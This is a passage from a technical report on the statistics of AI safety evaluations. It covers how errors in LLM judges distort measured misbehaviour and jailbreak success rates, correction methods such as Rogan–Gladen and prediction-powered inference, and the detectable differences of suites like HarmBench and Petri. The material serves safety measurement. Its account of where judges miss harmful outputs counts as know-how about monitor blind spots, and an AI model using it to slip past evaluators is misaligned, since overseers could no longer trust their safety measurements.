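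If the judge's error rates differ between systems, they can also hide a real difference in behavior. Suppose A misbehaves in 1% of rollouts and B in 0.5%. The observed rates are equal when the judge's false-alarm rate is 3.00% for A and 3.44% for B. Checking directly for such a small discrepancy would be impractical, because detecting it would take about 25,000 harmless rollouts from each system, all with trusted labels.

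Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for the distortion:

observed difference − true difference = bias for A − bias for B

where the bias for each system is

false-alarm rate × (1 − p) − miss rate × p

A single accuracy figure for the judge doesn't reveal this difference in bias. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then compared how often they made unsupported claims after various follow-up prompts. On 288 responses, an automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1). Yet its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another, although with only 48 responses per prompt, a statistical test could not rule out chance.

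A second check, on 300 matched cases, gave clearer evidence. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims with a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than with a neutral prompt. The reference labels put the increase at 2.3 points, and it could have been zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher than the reference estimate, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. In two other comparisons, the scorer and the reference labels agreed on the direction of the difference. Crayton compared prompts, not systems. Its reference labels also came from another language model, so the study shows that two automatic scorers can give different estimates of a difference, but not which estimate is right.

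### The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

Judges may be especially unreliable on adversarial attacks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges in this setting using human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, either directly or through one of several attacks. An automatic judge screened the outputs, and people rated the ones it flagged from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves and paid annotators to rate another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the annotators' ratings and agreed with 95% of them about whether the output was harmful.

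The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half of the outputs for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the type of harm. Average accuracy across all the judges was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Changing the judges' cut-offs did not solve the problem.

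On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the shrinkage factor is twice the accuracy minus 1. At 57% accuracy, the factor is 0.14, so about six sevenths of any true difference would disappear. The variation between models and attacks is just as serious, because it can make results appear to differ when there is no true difference.

Some attacks also give the judge many more chances to make a mistake, because they make many attempts at each request and evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. With a specificity of 0.97 and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3% for one attempt, 26% for ten and 95% for a hundred. In one comparison from the audit, an attack that generates many responses to each request fell from the highest success rate to the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's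 reported rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed as harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

They also propose keeping only the 41 requests that judges score most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. A safety team that did this would test only for kinds of harm that are easy to recognize.

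The audit measured false alarms but not misses, because people labelled only the outputs the first judge flagged. Its corrections can therefore only lower the attack success rates, even though the first judge may have missed some harmful outputs. The screening also removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score, so the judges' accuracy over a whole evaluation would probably be much higher than 57%. The audit tested specialized safety judges, some built on old models, but no current frontier models.

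The paper also gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, and the two batches add up to 6,642. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but swaps the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. If the counts are right, only about a fifth of the first judge's flags were correct.

### When majority voting helps

A common response to unreliable verdicts is to ask the judge several times and take the majority. If the errors are independent and each verdict is wrong with probability x, the majority of three is wrong with probability

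3x² − 2x³

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, voting would cut the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.26% and the miss rate from 10% to 2.8%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would then take about 6,600 scenarios per system instead of 29,000.

Most of this benefit is possible with far fewer ratings. Rosenbloom and colleagues recommend repeating a medical test only when the first result is positive, and counting a case if at least two of three results are positive. For the judge in the example, this rule gives a miss rate of 10.9% and lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.18%. It needs about 6,600 scenarios and averages at most 1.08 ratings per rollout instead of three. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a similar saving for judges that monitor an educational AI product. Each panel stops as soon as one judge passes the output, so most outputs need only one call.

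These gains depend on the errors being independent, but a judge that scores a rollout wrongly will often do so again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges choose the better of two responses several times. The errors in repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset for judges from the Qwen3 family, and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

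Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of such votes to within 2 percentage points with a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of a wrong verdict. Applying the model separately to harmful and harmless rollouts shows how correlation would affect three votes in the example.

| Correlation between repeated errors | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Scenarios per system, 1% against 0.5% |
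|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26% | 2.8% | 6,600 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 28,000 |
| 0.95 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 29,000 |

At a correlation of 0.7, tripling the number of ratings reduces the number of scenarios needed by only about 5%. Voting can also make verdicts on individual rollouts less accurate. If a judge is wrong 60% of the time on a particular rollout, the majority of three verdicts is wrong 65% of the time.

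A team can tell from a small pilot whether voting is worth trying. On average, a majority vote of three changes the first verdict half as often as two repeated verdicts disagree. In the study by Weng and colleagues, repeated verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.7% of the time, so voting would change only about 0.35% of its verdicts, some of them for the worse. Voting also wouldn't remove that judge's sensitivity to the wording of the safety policy. For the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol, equivalent wordings changed verdicts no more often than simple repetition did, but repeated verdicts disagreed 6.3% of the time, so voting would change about 3% of its verdicts.

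Different judges vote less alike, but they often make the same errors too. In the safety comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges from different companies were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. On the general test, voting raised accuracy from 92% to 93%. When all nine judges in Kohli's study of sentence pairs agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right.

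A human reviewer may not make the same mistakes as the judge, and reviewing only the flagged outputs takes little time when misbehaviour is rare. In the clinical trial, Lee and colleagues had people check only the passages that the classifier flagged. This took 34 hours, compared with an estimated 2,000 for a manual search that stopped at each patient's first recorded discussion. The checks lowered the detectable difference from 7.6 points to 5.7. In the 1% example, a developer could run 5,200 scenarios on each version and have people check about 380 flagged outputs in total. If the reviewers made no mistakes, this would be as informative as running 29,000 scenarios per version without human checks. The judge's misses would remain, and they could distort the comparison if they were more common for one version.

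## Buying expert labels to correct a cheap judge

When people review only the flagged rollouts, they remove false alarms but find none of the harmful rollouts that the judge passed. Adding judges will catch some of these, but not the ones that every judge passes. To measure errors that all judges share, a team needs trusted labels, usually from experts, on both passed and flagged rollouts.

### Errors that every judge makes

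In Kohli's study of sentence pairs, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In about half of the shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction where most of the 100 human annotators did not. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the real panel and one with independent errors, even with access to the correct answers.

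More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which was right 91 to 93% of the time on a general test. The three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors correlated at 0.56 on that test and at 0.60 on safety comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more errors than weak ones. Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all of a specialized decision model's confident errors, and that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

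A pilot without trusted labels can't reveal errors that all its judges share, however many judges it has. If every judge overlooks the same harmful detail, the judges agree, and the scenario appears to provoke less misbehaviour than it does. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

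A team that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the earlier judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed rate of 3.87% gives a corrected rate of (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges. The team estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of rollouts that both the judge and trusted people have scored.

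If p is the true rate and q the observed rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of rollouts that only the judge scored, m₀ is the number of harmless rollouts in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of harmful ones. Adding scenarios shrinks only the first term, so with unlimited scenarios the calibration set alone would determine the precision.

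In the paper's example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 30% of rollouts. The paper gives about 200 labels as the calibration set needed for a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. This is optimistic, because the paper's formula gives a width of 0.13 for 200 labels in total and just under 0.10 for 200 positive and 200 negative labels. The example is also favourable because the observed rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge flagged 50% of rollouts, 200 labels would give a width of 0.21, and reaching 0.10 would take nearly 900.

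Measuring rare behaviour takes far more labels. With a true rate of 1%, the judge from the earlier example and 200 labelled harmless rollouts, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points even with unlimited scenarios, which is larger than the rate being measured.

The team can improve precision by choosing how many labels of each kind to collect. The paper's approximate rule is

m₀ / m₁ = (1/q − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate)

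For the example judge, this rule gives about four harmless rollouts for every three harmful ones at a true rate of 30%, and about 14 for every harmful one at 1%. The optimum at 1% is 56 to one, which the rule misses because it uses the observed rate in place of the much lower true rate. Even so, its variance is only 4% above the minimum, while an equal split nearly doubles the variance. The paper suggests first estimating the two error rates from a pilot of ten labels of each kind.

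Finding enough harmful rollouts can be difficult. If a team takes them only from rollouts the judge flagged, the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%, because the sample leaves out every harmful rollout it missed. The harmful examples have to come from a source that does not depend on the judge.

A team could also ignore the judge and calculate the rate from human labels alone. With unlimited scenarios and a random calibration set, the example judge's corrected rate is more precise than the human-only rate only when the true rate is between about 4% and 88%. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 to improve on human labels alone, even at the most favourable true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges in the paper was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena votes, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

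### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge scores every rollout, and people label a random sample. Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 rollouts. People label a random 500 of them and find 4% harmful, while the judge flagged 7% of the same 500. The judge's rate was 3 percentage points too high on this sample, so the team subtracts 3 points from 6% and reports 3%.

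The method can make an estimate worse if the judge is poor, because the difference between human and judge scores may vary more than the human scores themselves. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge average on the other rollouts − judge average on the labelled ones)

A weight λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The team chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. With unlimited scores from the example judge, the best λ is 0.89 at a true rate of 30% but only 0.23 at 1%.

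Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for the case where the labelled rollouts are a random sample of the test data. They proved that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ for pass/fail scores. Their formulas give the number of human labels each method needs with the example judge and unlimited judge scores.

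| Method | True rate 30%, standard error 2 points | True rate 1%, standard error 0.25 points | The same, with a specificity of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 525 | 1,584 | 1,584 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 156 | 6,280 | 374 |
| PPI | 127 | 4,780 | 318 |
| PPI++ | 121 | 1,265 | 303 |

When the behaviour is common, all three corrections save at least 70% of the expert labels. When it is rare, two of them are much worse than ignoring the judge, and the third, PPI++, saves only 20%. Cutting the judge's false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.1% makes all three worthwhile for rare behaviour too.

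Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels in each sample would alone have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were barely better than guessing for some pairs of models, so their verdicts did not narrow the interval even with the best correction.

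When there are few labels, limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range can help. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, took such ranges from the labelled data and estimated the failure rate and both error rates together. On a dataset of unsafe model outputs, this lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and by over 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The method also introduces a small bias. When failures are rare, that bias comes mainly from a wrong range for the false-alarm rate.

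### The share of rollouts to label

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the share of rollouts that people should label for a fixed budget:

share = √((judge cost / human cost) × judge error / (human variance − judge error))

"Judge error" is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score, and "human variance" is the variance of the human scores. Suppose the human variance is 0.25, the judge error is 0.05 and a judge's rating costs 1% as much as a human label. The best share is then √(0.01 × 0.05 / 0.20), or 5%.

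If a human label costs $10, a budget of $1,000 buys 100 labels and gives a standard error of 5.0 points. If humans label only 5% of rollouts, the average cost per rollout is $0.60, so the same budget covers 1,667 rollouts, about 83 of them with human labels. The standard error falls to 2.7 points, and the variance is about 3.5 times lower. Any share from 2% to 10% reduces the variance at least threefold.

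These figures assume the rollouts are free. If writing and running each scenario costs $1, that dollar belongs in the judge cost, because the team pays it for every rollout. The best share then rises to 17%, and the advantage over human labels alone falls from 3.5 times to about 2 times.

By the same formula, people should label everything if the judge's error is nearly as large as the human variance or larger. That is the case for the example judge at a true rate of 1%, where the judge error is 0.031 and the human variance is only 0.0099. The team can still use the judge by replacing each flag with the probability that a flagged rollout is harmful, which is 23% here. At the same prices and with free rollouts, this saves only about 12% of the money.

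### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that there is a general limit to such savings. If people label a random sample, a judge's pass/fail verdicts can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This holds for any unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels, even with unlimited verdicts. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half. Correction then saves at most half of the human labels.

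In a safety evaluation, success means behaving well, so the limit applies whenever the judge errs at least as often as the system misbehaves. When the system misbehaves in 1% of rollouts, the judge with a specificity of 0.97 errs in 3.1% of rollouts, which is why PPI++ saves only 20% of the labels. With a specificity of 0.999, the judge errs in 0.2% of rollouts, so the limit does not apply and PPI++ saves 81% of the labels.

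High agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how useful a judge will be. When a behaviour is rare, a judge that never flags it agrees with the human labels on almost every case, but it doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving on MMLU when one model's answers replace the answer key. Correction could double the value of a label only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, correction did not double it for any of the six models tested. The models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its condition.

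### More labels for doubtful rollouts

The limit applies when every rollout is equally likely to get a human label. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a rule for choosing which rollouts to label. Each rollout's chance of being labelled should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, capped at 100%. Dividing each correction by that chance keeps the average unbiased.

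This helps most when the behaviour is rare. In the 1% example, a flagged rollout has a 23% chance of being harmful, compared with about 0.1% for an unflagged one. If human labels cost $10 and judge ratings cost $0.10, people label about 95% of the flagged rollouts and 7% of the others under the rule. Reaching a standard error of 0.25 points then takes 3,700 rollouts and about 390 human labels, at a total cost of $4,300. Reaching it with only human labels would cost $15,800. The saving shrinks if rollouts are expensive, because the targeted design needs more than twice as many as human labelling alone.

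The standard error makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. The unflagged rollouts would contain about four harmful ones, and the 7% sample would miss all of them about 75% of the time, giving an estimate close to 0.9%. When the sample does contain one, that rollout counts about 14 times and adds nearly 0.4 points to the estimate. A team that uses this design should therefore report an upper limit for the judge's misses.

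It should also give every rollout some chance of being labelled, even when the judge is confident, because the errors that the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shared most were confident ones.

In practice, targeting has saved less because judges are poor at recognizing their own doubtful cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, using a small model as the cheap judge and repeated verdicts from a larger one in place of human labels. Targeting needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive judge alone required. Most of this saving came from combining the two judges, and labelling randomly chosen examples did almost as well. Knowing exactly where the cheap judge erred would often have saved much more. When no similar dataset was available for setting the targeting rule, the researchers labelled all of the first 200 examples,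 which is more than many safety teams could afford.

Carefully choosing which rollouts experts label can also help a team that only wants to know how good its judge is. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of selecting cases for experts to label and measured agreement between judge and experts up to 41% more precisely than with random selection.

### When the labelled rollouts differ from the rest

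Teams often reuse an old calibration set, and half of its rollouts may be harmful because it was built to study the judge's errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works on such a set if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but PPI does not. On a half-harmful set, the example judge flags 46.5% of rollouts, 3.5 points too few. PPI then adds 3.5 points to the 3.87% observed in the new evaluation, which gives 7.4% when the true rate is 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found the same pattern in simulations, where only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased as the share of positive cases in the calibration set changed.

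Neither method is safe if the judge's error rates change, and they may differ between systems. In the earlier example, both systems misbehave in 1% of rollouts, but their uncorrected rates differ by 1.0 point because the judge's specificity is 0.97 for system A and 0.98 for system B. If the team measures the judge's errors on A and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to both, the false difference grows to 1.1 points, because the correction divides it by 0.87. A worse judge would make the divisor smaller and increase the distortion.

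In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested a Gemma 4 judge on two models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correction divides by the judge's shrinkage factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models on mathematics questions but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology questions. In biology, sharing one calibration set between the models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained accurate.

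The safest approach is to label a random sample of each system's own rollouts in the current evaluation, so that the sample represents the rest in both the true rate and the judge's errors. This costs more when there are many systems, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes calibrating the judge once and then auditing each new system with a few labels. If the corrected scores are wrong on average for a system, the team recalibrates or reports no absolute score for it. In a test that used GPT-5 as the source of trusted labels, the calibration held for three of the four new configurations. It failed for the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, and the audit detected the failure.

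When misbehaviour is rare, a small audit can miss differences that matter. Checking for the one-percentage-point difference in false-alarm rate between A and B would take about 3,800 labelled harmless rollouts from each system.

### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. For rare behaviour, even a small rate of human error can badly distort the estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Suppose 1% of rollouts are harmful, and experts label all of these correctly but mislabel 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. About half of the "harmful" rollouts in a random calibration set are then harmless. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts', a judge with 90% sensitivity appears to have only 47%. A second opinion on every rollout that an expert labels harmful would remove most of these mistakes, and would cost little because there are few such rollouts.

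Sometimes experts disagree too much for their labels to correct a judge. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 90 cases using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.6 between AI models but only 0.17 between human raters. The agreement between models would have suggested that the judge was fairly reliable, even though there was no reliable human standard to test it against. The study recommends using fewer categories with conditions that raters can check, and measuring human agreement before scoring any judge.

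Clearer instructions won't settle disagreements about values, such as how much risk is acceptable in a helpful answer. For these cases, *Judging with Confidence* (2025), like Homan and colleagues, treats the whole distribution of human judgments as the target. A team that needs a single rate can define it as the average verdict across a stated pool of experts. PPI can estimate this average from one expert label per rollout if the team assigns experts to rollouts at random. If one expert labels everything, that expert's strictness biases the corrected rate, just as a single judge's would.

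## The smallest differences that published evaluation suites can detect

Researchers and developers compare models on a handful of well-known safety suites. The smallest difference between two systems that such a comparison would usually detect, the MDE, is 2.8 standard errors of the difference. For most of these suites, the MDE is between 10 and 20 percentage points when systems misbehave about half the time.

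### Eight suites and their judges

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench test a model with harmful requests, often combined with a jailbreak (a prompt that tries to defeat the model's safety training). In *HarmBench* (2024), a classifier decides whether each response carries out the requested behaviour. The judge in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) scores how useful a response would be to someone with the forbidden aim, because jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing often make its answers worse. In JailbreakBench, a language model gives each response one overall verdict.

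*AgentHarm* (2024) gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud or harassment. *AILuminate* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons' general safety benchmark. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an "auditor" model improvises a conversation from short written instructions, called a seed, and three judges score the transcript. Anthropic's Bloom generates many scenarios for one behaviour. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) presents AgentCIBench, which tests whether agents that work with a user's calendar, notes and messages reveal private details to the wrong person.

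| Suite | Scenarios | Runs of each | Judge | Agreement with people | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 (assumed) | Classifier based on Llama 2 13B | 88.3% | – |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 (assumed) | Language model with a rubric | 89.5% | – |
| JailbreakBench | 100 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | Language model, one overall verdict | 85.5%, on harder cases | – |
| AgentHarm | 110 tasks and 330 variants | 1 (assumed) | GPT-4o with a rubric for each task | – | – |
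| AILuminate | 12,000 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | Evaluator trained by MLCommons | – | – |
| Petri 2.0 | 181 | 2, one per auditor | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | – | 95% intervals |
| Bloom | 3 suites of 100 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Rank correlation 0.86 | Standard deviation across the 3 suites |
| AgentCIBench | 117 | 1 | Text matching and a language model | Kappa 0.89 | 95% intervals |

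A dash marks an unknown value. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. After version 2.0, it passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds, so the suite is still about the same size.

The percentages come from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The first set has 400 responses, including refusals. The second has 330 and is harder because it contains no outright refusals. Mu ran all the prompt-based judges on the same Qwen model, so the figures for StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench reflect their instructions, not the models their developers chose.

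Mu's results imply that the HarmBench judge has a sensitivity of about 0.86 and a specificity of about 0.91, and that the StrongREJECT judge has a sensitivity of about 0.88 and a specificity of about 0.92. On the harder set, the JailbreakBench judge had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.88.

A judge with respectable error rates like these can still be wrong about most of the outputs it flags when a model is under attack. The judge that screened outputs for *A Coin Flip for Safety* was a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT's judge, and only about a fifth of its flags were correct, if the paper's counts are right. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.92 would have about the same share of correct flags if about 2.4% of the outputs were harmful. That percentage is plausible when an attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, as one of the attacks did.

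### The calculation for HarmBench

Suppose two systems each comply with about half of HarmBench's 400 requests. Each verdict then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and

standard error of one rate = √(0.25/400) = 2.5 points

standard error of the difference = √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points

MDE = 2.8 × 3.5 = 9.9 points

The MDE of 9.90 points assumes a perfect judge. With the HarmBench judge's measured error rates, a true rate of 50% gives an observed rate of 0.86 × 50% + 0.09 × 50%, or 47.5%. At that rate, 2.8 standard errors come to 9.89 points. But the judge also shrinks every true difference to 0.77 times its size (0.86 + 0.91 − 1), so the MDE rises to 9.89 / 0.77, or 12.8 points.

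The same steps give the other MDEs, in percentage points.

| Suite | 50% rate, perfect judge | 50% rate, measured judge | 10% rate, perfect judge | 10% rate, measured judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 9.9 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 11.2 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 19.8 | 31 | 11.9 | 24 |
| AgentHarm | 9.4 to 18.9 | – | 5.7 to 11.3 | – |
| AILuminate | 1.8 | – | 1.1 | – |
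| Petri 2.0 | 10.4 to 14.7 | – | 6.2 to 8.8 | – |
| Bloom | 11.4 | – | 6.9 | – |
| AgentCIBench | 18.3 | – | 11.0 | – |

The 50% and 10% rates are assumptions, and so is the idea that the judge errs equally often on both systems. AgentHarm and Petri give scores between 0 and 1. Treating these scores as pass/fail verdicts yields the largest minimum detectable effect (MDE) possible for a given average score, so their true MDEs may be smaller.

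All the figures are for unpaired comparisons. If two systems' verdicts correlate at 0.5 across scenarios, pairing lowers each MDE by 29%. HarmBench's MDE with a perfect judge would then fall from 9.9 to 7.0 points. Bloom generated new suites for each model, so its published comparisons do not benefit from pairing.

The figures also apply only to one named judge with fixed instructions. For a conclusion that covers all wordings of those instructions similar to the twelve Zhang tested, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) could not fall below about 14 points.

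Judge errors matter more at the lower rate. Given its judge's measured error rates, HarmBench could reliably detect an improvement from a 10% misbehaviour rate only if the new system stopped nearly all of the misbehaviour. JADES, the most accurate judge in Mu's tests, splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. Using it on HarmBench would lower the MDE at a 10% rate from 9.6 to 8.2 points, as much as adding about 150 requests would. Its advantage may be smaller in practice, because its developers created the set of 400 responses used to measure these error rates. However, it also did best on the other set.

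### Scenarios and scores that are not independent

AgentHarm's range depends on how much independent information its variants add. If the 330 variants behaved like new tasks, the suite would have 440 independent scenarios and an MDE of 9.4 points. If each variant always gave the same result as its original task, the suite would have only 110 independent scenarios and an MDE of 18.9 points. Because 30% of the tasks are private, an outside team may have only about 77 originals, which raises the upper figure to 23 points.

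*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses AgentHarm with its default judge, points out that narrow rubric checks can take marks off a run that looks successful. The lost marks lower the measured harm.

Petri produces 1,086 scores for each model because three judges score all 362 transcripts, but the number of independent scenarios is between 181 and 362. Both auditors start from the same 181 seeds, and scoring a transcript three times reveals little more about the model than scoring it once. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) at a 50% rate is therefore larger than the 6.0 points calculated by treating all 1,086 scores as independent.

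AILuminate is by far the largest suite, but its prompts are split across 12 hazard categories. With 1,000 prompts in each, the MDE for one category at a 50% rate would be 6.3 points. According to Messing, the first version of AILuminate used several judges together, while versions since 1.2 use a single evaluator, so a score change between them could come from the change in judging.

Bloom's error bars are easy to misread. Gupta and colleagues show one standard deviation across three suites on either side of each average, whereas a 95% interval based on three values would extend about 2.5 standard deviations each way. If two models have equally long bars, the difference between their averages is significant only if it exceeds about 2.3 standard deviations. The bars stop overlapping once the averages are more than 2.0 standard deviations apart, so two models can have clearly separate bars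 without differing significantly.

### Kaur's audit of eight suites

In many categories, frontier models comply with plainly harmful requests much less than 10% of the time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) tested whether eight suites, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, could detect that a new model had halved a 1% harm rate. Kaur simulated each comparison 8,000 times with a perfect judge and counted how often the result was significant.

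The chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. It was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests. An 80% chance would require 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, or 4,670 in the usual two-sided test.

The suites at both ends of the range do not try to elicit harm. XSTest, at the bottom, uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench, at the top, consists of 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites as evidence that a model is safe to release, and because the calculation uses only the number of prompts.

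The percentages also match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 10% to 47%. Judge errors would lower these percentages further. With the error rates that Mu's data imply, HarmBench's one-sided chance of detecting the halving would drop from 18.7% to about 7%, compared with 5% for a test with no information. That estimate may be too pessimistic for a model that refuses nearly everything, because plain refusals are easier to judge than the responses Mu used.

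The suites are much better at detecting a halving of the harm rate when the initial rate is higher. At an initial rate of 8%, half of them had at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Why a small suite can still bound one system's harm rate

A suite that is too small to compare two systems may be large enough to show that one system's harm rate is low. On 400 requests, a system with a 1% harm rate gives four harmful responses on average, and one with a 0.5% rate gives two. These counts typically vary by 2 and 1.4 respectively by chance, so their ranges overlap heavily.

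Suppose a team tests one system and finds no harmful responses in 400 independent trials. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only 1.8% of the time (0.99 to the power of 400). The team can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more without data on a second system. In general, zero cases in n independent trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate.

| Independent prompts, none harmful | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
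|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 313 | 0.95% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, and Kaur finds that seven of the eight suites have that many. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time.

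Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result supports one harm rate over another. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Even a single harmful response favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at 1%. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

Strong evidence is hard to obtain, though, because a system with a harmful-response rate of 0.5% has only a 7% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts. To be likely to get a clean result, a system must be several times safer than the limit a team wants to prove. With 400 prompts, a system with a 0.1% rate has a 67% chance of a clean result, and a single harmful response raises the upper limit on the rate from 0.75% to about 1.2%.

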